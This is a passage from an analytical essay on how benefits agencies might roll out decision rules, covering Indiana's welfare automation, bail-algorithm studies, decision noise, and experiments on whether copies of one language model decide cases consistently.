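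The alarm depends on someone adding up complaints across offices. Without that person, hardly anyone would see a pattern, because the 200 mistakes that surface on day 61 of the uniform start are spread across 1,000 offices, so most have heard of none. Suppose instead that an office raises the alarm only after five mistakes of its own. The first offices reach five on day 85 whether or not the others started with them. By then, the uniform start has harmed 17,000 people, and the start with 10 offices a day has harmed 7,310. Staggering no longer delays the alarm, but both totals are much higher than with a central count.

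The calculation also assumes the same delay for every mistake, which puts the uniform start at a disadvantage. Suppose 1 mistake in 20 surfaces on the day it happens, because the claimant phones at once, and the rest still take 60 days. With a uniform start, the agency then receives 10 complaints a day and raises the alarm on day 10, after 2,000 wrong denials. The 10-a-day start does slightly worse, with 2,070 wrong denials by day 45. Only the slowest rollout still results in fewer than the uniform start, at about 1,140. An agency that hears quickly from even a small share of the people it has wronged may therefore gain little from starting unevenly.

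Finally, the offices that adopt a rule early must resemble those that adopt it late, and head office must withdraw the rule as soon as problems are reported. Indiana met neither condition. Its first counties were relatively rural, and its officials had received plenty of complaints months before they stopped expanding. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Federal Support for Enrollment and Application Processing Costs* records that in November 2009 an under-secretary eventually wrote to food stamp administrators in every state, warning them that outsourced intake had made enrolment more cumbersome.

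### What waiting costs when the policy is good

Slow adoption looks much less attractive if the policy works. Supporters of Indiana's reform thought the old system did harm every day it continued. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress Should Not Block Welfare Modernization in Indiana* pointed out that applicants had to meet their caseworker in person during working hours. Heinrich and Malatesta report that 48 per cent of clients found it hard to reach a caseworker. The state put the error rate at 25 per cent for TANF applications and about 35 per cent for standard decisions on long-term nursing care.

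The old system was better in other respects. From 2001 to 2007, it wrongly refused or closed food stamp cases at a rate below the national average, according to the Los Angeles Times. But the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Judge orders state to improve food-stamp processing* reported that when Daniels dropped IBM, he planned to keep the call centres, document scanning and website, and to combine them with face-to-face help. The counties that escaped the failure had also gone without these improvements.

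The benefits agency can calculate this loss. Suppose the new rule prevents one wrong denial in every 500 cases instead of causing one. If all offices switch at once, the rule protects claimants everywhere from the first day. If 10 offices switch each day, the agency decides 4.95 million cases under the old rule before the rollout ends, and wrongly denies 9,900 people whom the new rule would have protected. At 2 offices a day, the rollout takes 500 days and the number of people wrongly denied rises to 49,900.

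Starting 10 offices a day therefore saves 7,230 people from a wrong denial if the rule is bad, but leaves 9,900 people without their benefits if it is good. On these numbers, the slower start is worthwhile only if the chance that the rule is bad exceeds about 58 per cent, or 82 per cent at 2 offices a day. An agency would be unlikely to adopt a rule it thought that likely to fail.

The case for a staggered start is stronger when a bad policy would do more harm than a good one would prevent. If a good rule would prevent only one wrong denial in 5,000 cases, while a bad one would cause one in 500, starting 10 offices a day is worthwhile once the chance of a bad rule exceeds about 12 per cent. The case is also stronger when the harm outlasts the policy. Four years after Indiana ended the IBM system, Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2 per cent lower than in the others.

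Much of the harm from delaying a good rule comes from continuing to wait after the early offices have shown that it works. In the 2-a-day rollout, head office would have heard about a bad rule by day 82. If it heard nothing by then and started all the remaining offices the next morning, the delay would cause about 15,000 wrong denials instead of 49,900. An agency can plan to do this, including when it updates an AI model. Unplanned delays don't end early in this way, because an office waiting for its forms won't get them any sooner when the early offices report no trouble.

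## The case for treating every case the same way

A slow rollout only delays a better rule for some claimants, but disagreement among officials disadvantages claimants assigned to stricter officials for as long as officials decide cases. Supporters of uniform decisions think this is reason enough to eliminate the disagreement, and they doubt that much would be lost. In their view, officials who depart from a good algorithm mostly add mistakes, one system is easier to check and repair than thousands of people, and an algorithm's own records contain comparison groups.

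### A lottery that nobody chose to enter

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, give examples such as two judges in one courthouse who sentence the same crime differently, and an official who decides one way on Monday and another on Wednesday. They define system noise as "unwanted variability in judgments that should ideally be identical" and warn that it can create "rampant injustice" (both quoted in Econlib).

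Maria Shriver's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from the book *Noise*, describes a study of US asylum applications that were assigned to judges at random. One judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another admitted 88 per cent.

Suppose each of these judges heard 100 similar applicants, of whom 50 deserved asylum. The strict judge would have wrongly refused at least 45 people and the lenient judge would have wrongly admitted at least 38, for a total of at least 83 mistakes in 200 cases. That minimum is the same if the share who deserved asylum was anywhere between 5 and 88 per cent, because changing the share only moves mistakes from one judge to the other. We can therefore tell that the pair made many mistakes without knowing who deserved asylum. These two judges are extremes, and the study is almost two decades old, so the figures don't describe asylum courts in general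 today.

Judges disagree about sentences even when given identical files, which differences in caseloads can't explain. In a University of Chicago podcast, the host described a 1981 study that gave about 200 judges the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges all agreed on a prison term in only three. In one case, the average term was 8.5 years and the longest was life. Sunstein, a legal scholar, said in the same podcast that such differences leave defendants "subject to a lottery".

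The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made a similar complaint about insurance. He told UBS that it is unfair for a customer's premium to depend on which underwriter handles the case, because people expect an organisation to "speak in one voice". A benefits claimant could say the same, because the claimant applies to the agency and has no reason to accept a refusal that the official at the next desk would not have given.

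This is a serious objection to valuing natural variation for what it teaches. The people New Jersey's harshest judge imprisoned were one side of a comparison that nobody made for decades. They bore all the harm and gained nothing from it. Some inconsistency doesn't even let researchers compare strict and lenient officials. When software developers estimated the same task on two different days, their answers differed by 71 per cent on average, according to the extract from *Noise*. An official who wavers like this treats people unequally without being stricter than anyone else on average.

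Consistency does not make a decision right, however. For decisions about amounts, statisticians split the average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the distance between the average decision and the correct one, and noise is the spread of decisions around their average. Suppose a claimant should get $100 a week. Half the officials would award $80 and half $120, so their bias is zero, their noise is $20 and their average squared error is 400. A model that awards everyone $90 has a bias of $10 and no noise, so its squared error is 100. If it awards everyone $70, its squared error is 900. In this example, the single model is more accurate than the officials as long as its bias is less than $20.

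The philosopher Kathleen Creel and others worry that uniformity is unfair because, if every employer uses one algorithm, the people it ranks badly will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how employers choose. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, 10 end up without one, whether employers use one algorithm or 90.

That reply does not carry over to benefits, because an agency has no fixed number of places to fill. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that when everyone above a fixed score succeeds, using different algorithms makes a person more likely to succeed somewhere. Suppose each official has a 30 per cent chance of refusing an eligible claimant, and the officials' mistakes are independent. If eligible claimants each applied three times, 2.7 per cent would be refused every time. If one model with the same error rate made all the decisions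 and always repeated its answer, 30 per cent would be refused every time.

But second chances favour people who know how to get them. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when employers use different algorithms, candidates improve their prospects by sending more applications, and wealthier people can usually send more. The New Jersey defendants who changed their pleas to avoid a severe judge had a similar advantage. A uniform system removes this advantage, but it also removes the second chance for people it has wrongly refused.

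### When officials override an algorithm

Someone who accepts that discretion causes some unfairness might still expect officials to use it to correct an algorithm's mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether they do, using data on 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

The city's algorithm was a points system that used facts such as age and criminal history to score each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial. It recommended detention for about 16 per cent of defendants. The judges were free to disagree. They released 54 per cent of the people it recommended detaining, and detained 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing.

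A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, so a low misconduct rate is weak evidence of skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores.

The records contained no direct answer to this, because the judges had detained some low-scoring defendants and nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have missed court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the outcome is missing for every case decided one way.

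Because cases were assigned to judges at random, Angelova and colleagues could estimate what the misconduct rate would have been if every defendant the algorithm recommended releasing had been released. Some judges released nearly everyone in this group and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among those released. They then extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100 per cent, where no outcomes would be missing, and got a misconduct rate of 13.8 per cent. They repeated this for other score cutoffs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges had chosen.

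An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but this estimate is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be as low as about 40 per cent.

The judges as a group seem to have detained many of the wrong people. They released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released committed misconduct. The estimated rate if everybody had been released was 14.7 per cent. These figures imply that the people in jail would have had a misconduct rate of roughly 9 per cent if released, well below the rate among those the judges let out, though the margin of error is wide. Still, Angelova and colleagues calculated that the city could have released about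 1,950 more people a year without raising the misconduct rate.

The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, but in a survey they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, none of which the algorithm used. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

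A city might therefore want to keep the six or so best judges and automate the rest, but the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to show which ones were best. Experience, party and legal training did not predict skill, though former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

Angelova and colleagues also cite evidence from other fields. Managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires, and most departures from a guideline for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. In another study, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more.

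Bail is an unusually favourable setting for an algorithm. The law gave judges one goal that the court could measure, and they generally decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. By contrast, an official deciding whether groceries from a sister count as "regular support" is interpreting a rule, and no later event will show which interpretation was right. The bail results are therefore a good reason to doubt officials' predictions, but a weaker one to doubt their reading of a vague law.

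Angelova and colleagues also relied on the inconsistency they criticised. Without comparing judges, they could say only that between 0 and 98 per cent of them did worse than the algorithm. If every judge had followed the algorithm's advice, all the defendants it flagged would have stayed in jail, and nobody could have counted how many would have behaved if released. A city may need to measure this only once if its defendants and algorithm stay the same, but this city had already updated its algorithm several times.

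### One system to inspect and correct

Suppose a claimant suspects that the benefits agency refused her because of her foreign surname. If an official made the decision, she can ask for the reasons, but the official may not know or admit that the surname mattered. Giving the official the same file under another name won't show whether it did either, because the official may remember the first file.

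If a model made the decision, an investigator can load the same weights and instructions, change only the surname and run the case again. The investigator can do this for thousands of claims overnight, and can also change the claimant's age or remove the mention of the sister's groceries. If the model's answers vary by chance, the investigator can run each version many times and compare the approval rates.

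In *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that algorithms can offer someone trying to prove discrimination forms of transparency that are otherwise unavailable. Designers also have to specify what the system should aim for, which exposes conflicts between values.

Having only one algorithm makes the search simpler still. In an example from Hedden and Raghavan, two employers each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C. The first employer's algorithm ranks them A, B, C, and the second's ranks them A, C, B. If the first employer chooses first, it hires A, the second hires C, and B gets no job. If the second employer chooses first, B gets a job and C does not. B's failure depends on both rankings and on who hired first, so an investigator who examined either algorithm alone would not find the cause. With a shared ranking, the candidate ranked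 last misses out whichever employer chooses first.

One system is also easier to repair. Once the agency has corrected the system's instructions, it can rerun every stored refusal and list the claimants whose result changes. It could then pay them what they are owed, including people who never complained. If thousands of officials had made the decisions, staff would have to reopen the files by hand and might disagree again about the answers.

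Kleinberg and colleagues warn that these benefits "do not happen automatically". For an investigator to rerun a case, the agency must have kept the exact model, its instructions and everything the model read. This is harder with an AI agent that looks things up as it works, because a database may have changed since then. An outside provider may also have withdrawn the model.

*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test for unjustified disparities that works on human decisions as well as machine ones. The test would flag hiring decisions that favour one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the decision-maker intended. An agency can therefore look for patterns of bias in its officials' records, although it cannot rerun one official's decision to find out why a particular claimant lost.

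Rerunning has a more basic limit, because it shows what a model would have decided and not what its decisions did to people. Each claimant has two possible outcomes:

- Y(1) is what happens to the claimant with the benefit.
- Y(0) is what happens to the same claimant without it.

When the agency refuses a claimant, it observes that person's outcome under refusal, Y(0), and can never observe their outcome under approval, Y(1). Rerunning the model may produce an approval, but the claimant has still gone without the money.

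Suppose the agency takes 10,000 refusals, deletes every mention of groceries and runs the cases again. The model now approves 800 of them, so mentioning groceries decided the outcome for those 800 people. The agency contacts them and learns that 200 have fallen behind on their rent. Some of those 200 might have fallen behind even with the benefit. The agency can't find out how many by rerunning cases, because it needs to know what happened to similar people who got the money.

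How much this matters depends on what has gone wrong. If groceries don't count under the law, the 800 refusals were mistakes whatever happened to the claimants afterwards, and rerunning the cases is enough to find them. Rerunning them is not enough when the model applies the rule exactly as legislators intended and the rule itself does harm. Detention's effect on guilty pleas was a harm of this second kind, and an investigator could not have found it by rerunning a perfectly consistent bail algorithm.

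### Comparison groups at an algorithm's cutoff

An algorithm that uses a cutoff can supply the missing comparison. Suppose the benefits agency approves everyone with a monthly income below $1,000. People who earn $995 and $1,005 are nearly identical, but only the first group gets the money. If the second group falls behind on rent more often, the benefit is the likely reason for the difference. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity.

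Narita and Yata (2021) extended the idea to complicated algorithms with many inputs in *Algorithm is Experiment*. A human official may refuse someone because of a tired voice on the phone, which researchers cannot adjust for afterwards. An algorithm that uses only recorded inputs cannot treat people with the same inputs differently because of anything else about them.

If the algorithm always gives the same inputs the same answer, though, those people all get the same decision and there is nobody to compare them with. Narita and Yata therefore look at cases with slightly different inputs. For a person with inputs x, they define an approximate propensity score:

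p(x) = the average of A(x*) over all points x* within a small distance d of x, as d shrinks to zero

Here A(x*) is the probability that the algorithm selects somebody with inputs x*. Far from any cutoff, everyone nearby gets the same answer, so p(x) is 0 or 1. On a straight cutoff, half the nearby points fall on each side, so p(x) is 0.5. Where two cutoffs meet at a right angle and a person must pass both, p(x) is 0.25. Narita and Yata proved that a researcher can measure the effect of a decision at x only where p(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. To estimate p(x), the researcher simulates many slightly altered versions of each case, runs the algorithm on them and counts how many it selects.

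They tried the method on $10 billion of US relief money for hospitals in the COVID-19 pandemic. A hospital qualified if it met three conditions:

- at least 20.2 per cent on an index of how many low-income patients it treated
- at least $25,000 of unpaid care per bed each year
- a profit margin of 3 per cent or less

Qualifying hospitals received between $5 million and $50 million. In a simple comparison across all hospitals, each extra $1 million was associated with 5.58 more beds occupied by confirmed or suspected COVID patients, so the money seemed to help hospitals take in more people. But the funding was designed to go to struggling hospitals, which differed from the others in many ways. When Narita and Yata compared hospitals close to the eligibility cutoffs, they found that the money had little or no effect on the number of COVID patients, even several months later.

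This is a strong example for supporters of uniform rules. The government applied one formula to the whole country, nobody's result depended on whether they got a harsh or a lenient official, and researchers could still correct a misleading result. However, the outcome studied was narrow. Relief money might have kept a hospital open or paid for protective equipment without changing how many COVID patients it had.

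Online businesses can use such records much faster. In *Machine learning as a natural experiment*, Narita, Aihara and colleagues used data from a Japanese fashion site's old algorithm to improve its recommendations, raising their click rate by about 40 per cent. But a shop sees a click within seconds, while a benefits agency may wait months to learn that someone has lost their home.

### When the advice changes at the line

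Cutoffs can also show how an algorithm influences the people who use it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies about 131,000 bail cases in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013. A checklist gave each defendant up to 24 points. Scores up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. Starting in June 2011, a new law recommended release without a money payment for everyone who scored below 14. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

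Defendants with 13 and 14 points were much alike, but comparing them was not enough to isolate the effect of the advice. The judge heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and the label alone might have changed the decision. Before June 2011, judges heard the same labels but received no advice. Albright therefore measured how much less often judges made lenient decisions for the 14-point group than for the 13-point group before the law, and subtracted this from the difference afterwards.

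The new law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had previously been optional, so the advice wasn't the only change. To find out how often judges had already been using the risk level, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the advice didn't. Judges seemed to have used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases before the law. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright estimated that the advice increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for borderline defendants.

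The judges learned nothing new about these defendants from the advice, since it followed directly from the risk level. Albright's explanation is that the advice protected them from blame, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point to the recommendation.

In choosing the cutoff, the legislature also decided how lenient bail should be. Before the law, only 32 per cent of defendants got lenient bail, but about 90 per cent scored below the cutoff of 14. A cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Setting it at 14 therefore made a large change in policy for every judge in the state, without changing how the checklist measured risk.

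Albright's Kentucky study shows that an algorithm's cutoff can produce useful evidence but may not be enough on its own. Albright could separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the label only by using records from before the advice began. The result also covers only judges' decisions, not whether the extra defendants they released kept their jobs or returned to court.

### People far from the line, and files without a score

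A national system handles more borderline cases than individual judges do, so it can compare outcomes more precisely. Suppose the benefits agency scores all of its 100,000 daily claims from 0 to 100, approves those above 50, and the scores are spread evenly. About 1,000 claims a day would fall within one point of the line on each side. After 30 days, there would be 30,000 on each side, enough to measure the difference in missed rent between the two groups with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. Comparing the two New Jersey judges' cases would have given a margin of about 14 points.

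But those claims are only 2 per cent of the total, and the people who make them may not resemble other claimants. If the model takes 40 points off for "regular support", a claimant who would have scored 80 scores 40 and loses the benefit. Neither score is close to the line, so comparing people at 49 and 51 doesn't show how the loss affects someone like her. If a benefit matters most to the people with the strongest claims, that comparison will understate the harm of wrongful refusals.

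Disagreement among officials can provide evidence about some of these people. The bail judges released more than half of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, including some well past the cutoff, so researchers could see how those people behaved. With a strictly enforced cutoff, researchers could have compared only the defendants next to the line. But disagreement provides no evidence about cases on which all officials agree, and the cutoff is the better guide for a government that wants to know what would happen if it moved the line slightly.

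An AI agent that reads letters may not have a cutoff. Narita and Yata's method requires a researcher to know the algorithm well enough to simulate it, which is possible if the model has been stored. It also requires a meaningful way to define a nearby case. A researcher can add $1 to an income, but there is no equivalent small step for a letter. Changing "my sister sometimes brings food" to "my sister always brings food" replaces only one word but may change the claimant's legal position. The agency could create a cutoff by telling the agent to score every letter and approve those above 50. But if the agent gave mostly round numbers, few letters would score just above or just below 50.

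Chance in the model's output could still allow a comparison between claimants, rather than between copies of the model. If the agency ran one claimant's letter through the model 100 times and got 70 approvals, luck largely decided what that claimant received. Researchers could compare approved and refused claimants whose letters had the same approval rate. These claimants would have faced the lottery that Kahneman and colleagues condemn, run by one model instead of many judges. How many claimants faced it would depend on how often copies of the model disagree.

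## Whether copies of one model make the same choice

If a benefits agency put copies of one model in all 1,000 of its offices, with the same instructions, the copies could still decide the same claim differently. If they disagreed often enough, the agency might keep some of the natural variation it had when people made the decisions. Experiments with legal cases, job applications and simulated markets suggest that copies disagree mostly by chance, and that their underlying preferences are much more alike than people's.

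### Where the differences come from

A language model gives each possible next word a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a word at random. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the highest scores. If the model must answer "refuse" or "approve", and "refuse" scores higher by an amount d, then at temperature T:

chance of refusal = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

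If d is 0.85, the chance of refusal is 85 per cent at a temperature of 0.5, 70 per cent at 1 and 60 per cent at 2. Copies disagree more often at higher temperatures, but "refuse" remains the more likely answer at every temperature.

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the top-scoring word, so identical copies should give identical answers, but sometimes they don't. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites an experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which several models decided hypothetical legal disputes at this setting, and some were inconsistent on up to half of the questions. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware, which depend on what else a machine is processing, can change which word scores highest when the scores are close.

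Posner and Saran's review also covers research by Waldon and colleagues, who found that slightly rewording a legal question often produced a markedly different response. One claimant may write that her sister "helps with food" and another that her sister "buys some of my food", and the model may refuse only the second. The difference would come from the wording of their letters, so if the two claimants swapped offices, each would probably get the same decision.

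Offices may also give their copies different instructions. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes an experiment in which models compared equally good CVs from a man and a woman. They chose the woman more often, but when they rated CVs one at a time, men and women did about equally well. An office that ranked claimants against each other could therefore reach different results from one that scored each claim separately. The background information given with a task can also matter. Varshney and Ganuthula (2025), in *Signal or Noise?*, had three models screen CVs for a multinational, for a startup and with no company named. Average scores differed significantly in four of the eight tests that involved only the models.

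Copies given different instructions can keep disagreeing, much as people did when they made the decisions and followed notes from different managers. But an agency that adopts a model to make its decisions consistent will probably give every office the same instructions.

Finally, offices may run different versions of a model. Posner and Saran found that on one legal question, the newest models followed the law every time, while some older ones did so slightly less often than human judges. Such differences last only until the slower offices update.

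### Scatter around a single judgment

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes the campaign group's tests of two AI recruitment platforms in early 2026. The group set up ten identical job listings and sent each one the same CV from a different test candidate. On the Talenteria platform, the CV for a legal job scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10. With a pass mark of 6, two of the ten candidates would have failed. In video interviews, the same scripted answers scored between 4.9 and 6.0.

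Both platforms consistently gave higher scores to CVs that ChatGPT had written, even when the CV contained the placeholder "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" instead of a degree. The scores otherwise look almost arbitrary, and identical copies of one ChatGPT CV scored 55 and 78 per cent on Manatal. Averaging ten scores would have made each candidate's result steadier but left the preference for machine-written text. Talenteria, the other platform, says it has since moved to a newer model, so the scatter may have changed.

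The same distinction matters for the benefits agency, where the disputed claims involve a sister's weekly groceries. Suppose that in one version of the agency, people decide these claims, and 700 offices always refuse them while 300 always approve them. In another version, every office uses a copy of one model, which has a 70 per cent chance of refusing each claim.

| | People with different views | Copies of one model |
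|---|---|---|
| Claims refused nationally | 70% | 70% |
| Two offices give the same answer | 58% | 58% |
| One office gives the same answer twice | 100% | 58% |
| Refusal rate in each office | 0% or 100% | about 70% |

The 58 per cent is 0.7² + 0.3², the chance that both offices refuse plus the chance that both approve. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) call this the agreement rate in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* and use it to measure how alike decision-makers are. The rate is the same in both agencies, so it can't show whether offices decide differently because they have different views or only by chance. To find out, head office would have to send some offices the same claim twice.

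Only the agency with human officials has both lenient and strict offices to compare, and staff who might object to the stricter reading. If refusing these claims is a legal mistake, every copy is prone to it. This is a correlated error, a mistake that several decision-makers make on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

Random variation in the model's decisions still helps claimants. Someone who applied three times would have a 34 per cent chance of being refused every time, whereas a strict human office would refuse them however often they applied. But an agency embarrassed by the inconsistency could run each claim 101 times and follow the majority. Its decisions would then be consistent, and it would refuse practically every claim that mentioned groceries.

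### Judges and models on the same cases

Two experiments allow a direct comparison between a model and human judges. In the first, reported in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided for another study. A general had been convicted of aiding crimes by an army he supported. Versions of the case differed in whether he regretted the violence or publicly ridiculed the court, and in whether precedent favoured upholding or reversing the conviction.

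The judges tended to favour the more sympathetic defendant, although sympathy was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had in an earlier version of the experiment. Prompting the model to behave like a federal judge didn't work, which suggests that instructions can't always recreate the variety of human decisions.

The later experiment used a more ordinary case, in which a woman was badly hurt in a car her friend was driving. Her damages for pain and suffering came to $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska did not, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. Judges told they sat in Wyoming had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Those told they sat in South Dakota had to work out which state was most closely connected to the dispute and use its law. The experimenters meant this to be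 the state where both people lived.

The 61 federal judges in the original study reached the legally correct result 52 per cent of the time. In Posner and Saran's replication, GPT-5 reached it every time, so two copies of it would always have agreed. If 52 per cent of judges were right in each version of the case, two judges given the same file would agree about half the time, the lowest average rate possible when there are only two answers.

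This is strong evidence that a recent model can be far more uniform than officials when the law gives a fairly clear answer. It is less clear what the agency would lose by replacing such judges. Each judge decided only once, so their disagreement could reflect settled differences in outlook or random variation like that produced by the recruitment platforms. Posner and Saran point out that South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion, so some of the "errors" there may have been deliberate. Legal realists have long argued that judges depart from the letter of the law for good reasons, and that these departures are part of how the law develops.

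Neither case was as vague as the phrase "regular support". Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that models contradicted themselves up to half the time on legal disputes, which may be a better guide to the groceries question, though the models they used were older. Hiring also requires loose judgment. Ballestero and colleagues cite research by Houser, Wang and Rao, who found that language models evaluated CVs more similarly to one another than human resources professionals did.

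### Ten applications to one supplier's models

The best evidence from real decisions comes from pymetrics, a company that assessed job applicants through online games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained its records on 3.4 million applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to recognise applicants who played the games like at least 50 of that employer's current staff. On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8 per cent of a position's applicants. Bommasani and colleagues count these applicants as rejected because recruiters were unlikely to look further at their applications.

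Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent got no recommendations. If the ten decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 0.418, the chance of this would have been 0.418 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 6,000. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendations, compared with about 3 per cent if the decisions had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful calculation using each position's own rejection rate and still found more people rejected from every position than chance predicts, however many positions they had applied to.

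Some of this excess would arise under any competent system, since a person who lacks a widely useful skill should do badly in many places. To show that it was unusual, Bommasani and colleagues compared it with the results of an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants whom every employer ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on which ones to ignore. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the excess at pymetrics came from real differences between applicants and how much from the algorithms.

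Pymetrics also let applicants take its games only once every 330 days and applied the stored results to later applications, so one distracted afternoon could count against someone for most of a year. Human officials at a benefits agency could create the same problem if they all relied on one faulty income record.

These models were also mostly related but not identical. Companies used only 42 of them for positions at more than one employer, and the same model rarely assessed an applicant at two employers. To find out what would have happened if people had applied more widely, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. If a single model with the average rejection rate had made all those decisions, about 42 per cent of applicants would have been rejected everywhere.

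Training each model on a different employer's staff therefore preserved much real disagreement. This disagreement was less useful to someone who could apply to only a few jobs. When Bommasani and colleagues limited the simulation to positions that each applicant might plausibly want, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

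The models also differed in whom they disadvantaged. Among applicants who stated their race, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants overall, a gap small enough to satisfy the usual US guideline. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found a gap against Black applicants large enough to prompt scrutiny in 10.6 per cent of positions. An investigator could therefore compare a fair model with an unfair one, as long as the figures for each position were kept separate.

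### Telling copies to differ

Ballestero and colleagues asked people and language models simple questions, such as naming a city or a colour. They recruited 301 people and asked each of 16 models 12 questions, 50 times in each version of the experiment. When nothing depended on the answer, two people agreed on average 14 per cent of the time, and two copies of the same model 58 per cent.

In another version, participants earned a reward only if their answer differed from a partner's. People could win a $1 bonus, while the models' instructions only mentioned a reward. Agreement fell to 4 per cent among people and 27 per cent among copies. Even with this incentive, copies matched about twice as often as people who had no reason to differ.

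The models' written reasoning usually contained the right strategy, which was to avoid obvious answers and pick an obscure one. But copies that reason in the same way can arrive at the same obscure city. When Ballestero and colleagues told the models that they were facing an identical copy, the agreement rate fell by only 2 percentage points. Raising the temperature lowered it more, and so did assigning each copy a human persona with a particular age, occupation and education. In both cases the copies still matched more often than people did.

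The models could easily list 100 valid answers, and when they had to write such a list and pick from it at random, two copies agreed only 12 per cent of the time. The rate of agreement also varied widely between models. When told to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11 per cent of the time and copies of Gemma3-27B matched 93 per cent.

Naming a city differs greatly from deciding a benefit claim, since there is no correct city and no file to read. But agents also tend to make the same choices in longer tasks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents based on one model started building a computer game together. Each had to name its own branch of the code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". When agents had to create "something impressive", more than half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran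 into similar failures.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and won't all run on the same company's models. But the benefits agency's copies would share one model and one set of instructions, and most would start each claim without any history.

### When copies can see each other's answers

Even the scatter between copies may disappear if they learn what the others have chosen. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent in a simulated group one of two meaningless options at random. They then took one agent at a time, showed it everyone else's current choice and asked it to choose again. Nothing in the prompt told agents to agree, but most models tended to pick the more popular option, roughly according to this formula:

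P = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

- P is the chance that the agent picks the first option.
- m is the first option's lead, meaning the share of agents who favour it minus the share who favour the other.
- β is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. At zero, agents choose by coin toss.
- tanh is a function that rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1.

Suppose 60 of 100 agents happen by chance to favour the first option, so that m is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent picks that option with a probability of 60 per cent, and the lead doesn't grow. If β is 3, the probability is 77 per cent. Once 77 agents favour the option, the probability rises to 96 per cent, and the group soon agrees completely.

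Larger groups need a stronger majority force to reach full agreement, about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the force also weakened as the group grew. Groups based on Llama 3 70B stopped reaching agreement at around 30 agents, and those based on GPT-4o at around 80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had more than enough majority force at 1,000, the largest size tested. These models are from 2024, and more capable models could generally agree in larger groups, so current models may well have a higher limit.

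*Science Advances* published the study in 2026. Öz (2026) points out in a news report on it, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the agents had no correct answer to find, no memory and no information that others lacked. An agent with a good reason to disagree might have resisted the majority.

The result could still matter to an agency that let its copies look up how other offices had decided similar claims. If seven of the first ten groceries claims happened to be refused, later copies might treat refusal as the normal answer. The agency would then lose both the variation in its decisions and its chance of discovering that the first few were due to luck.

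### Whether a copy with local evidence would speak up

Copies that read different files can have different information. A copy that handles claims in a poor town may find that several people missed their rent after their claims were refused, while copies elsewhere find nothing unusual. If that copy reported this and the others gave the report enough weight, identical copies could still produce a local warning.

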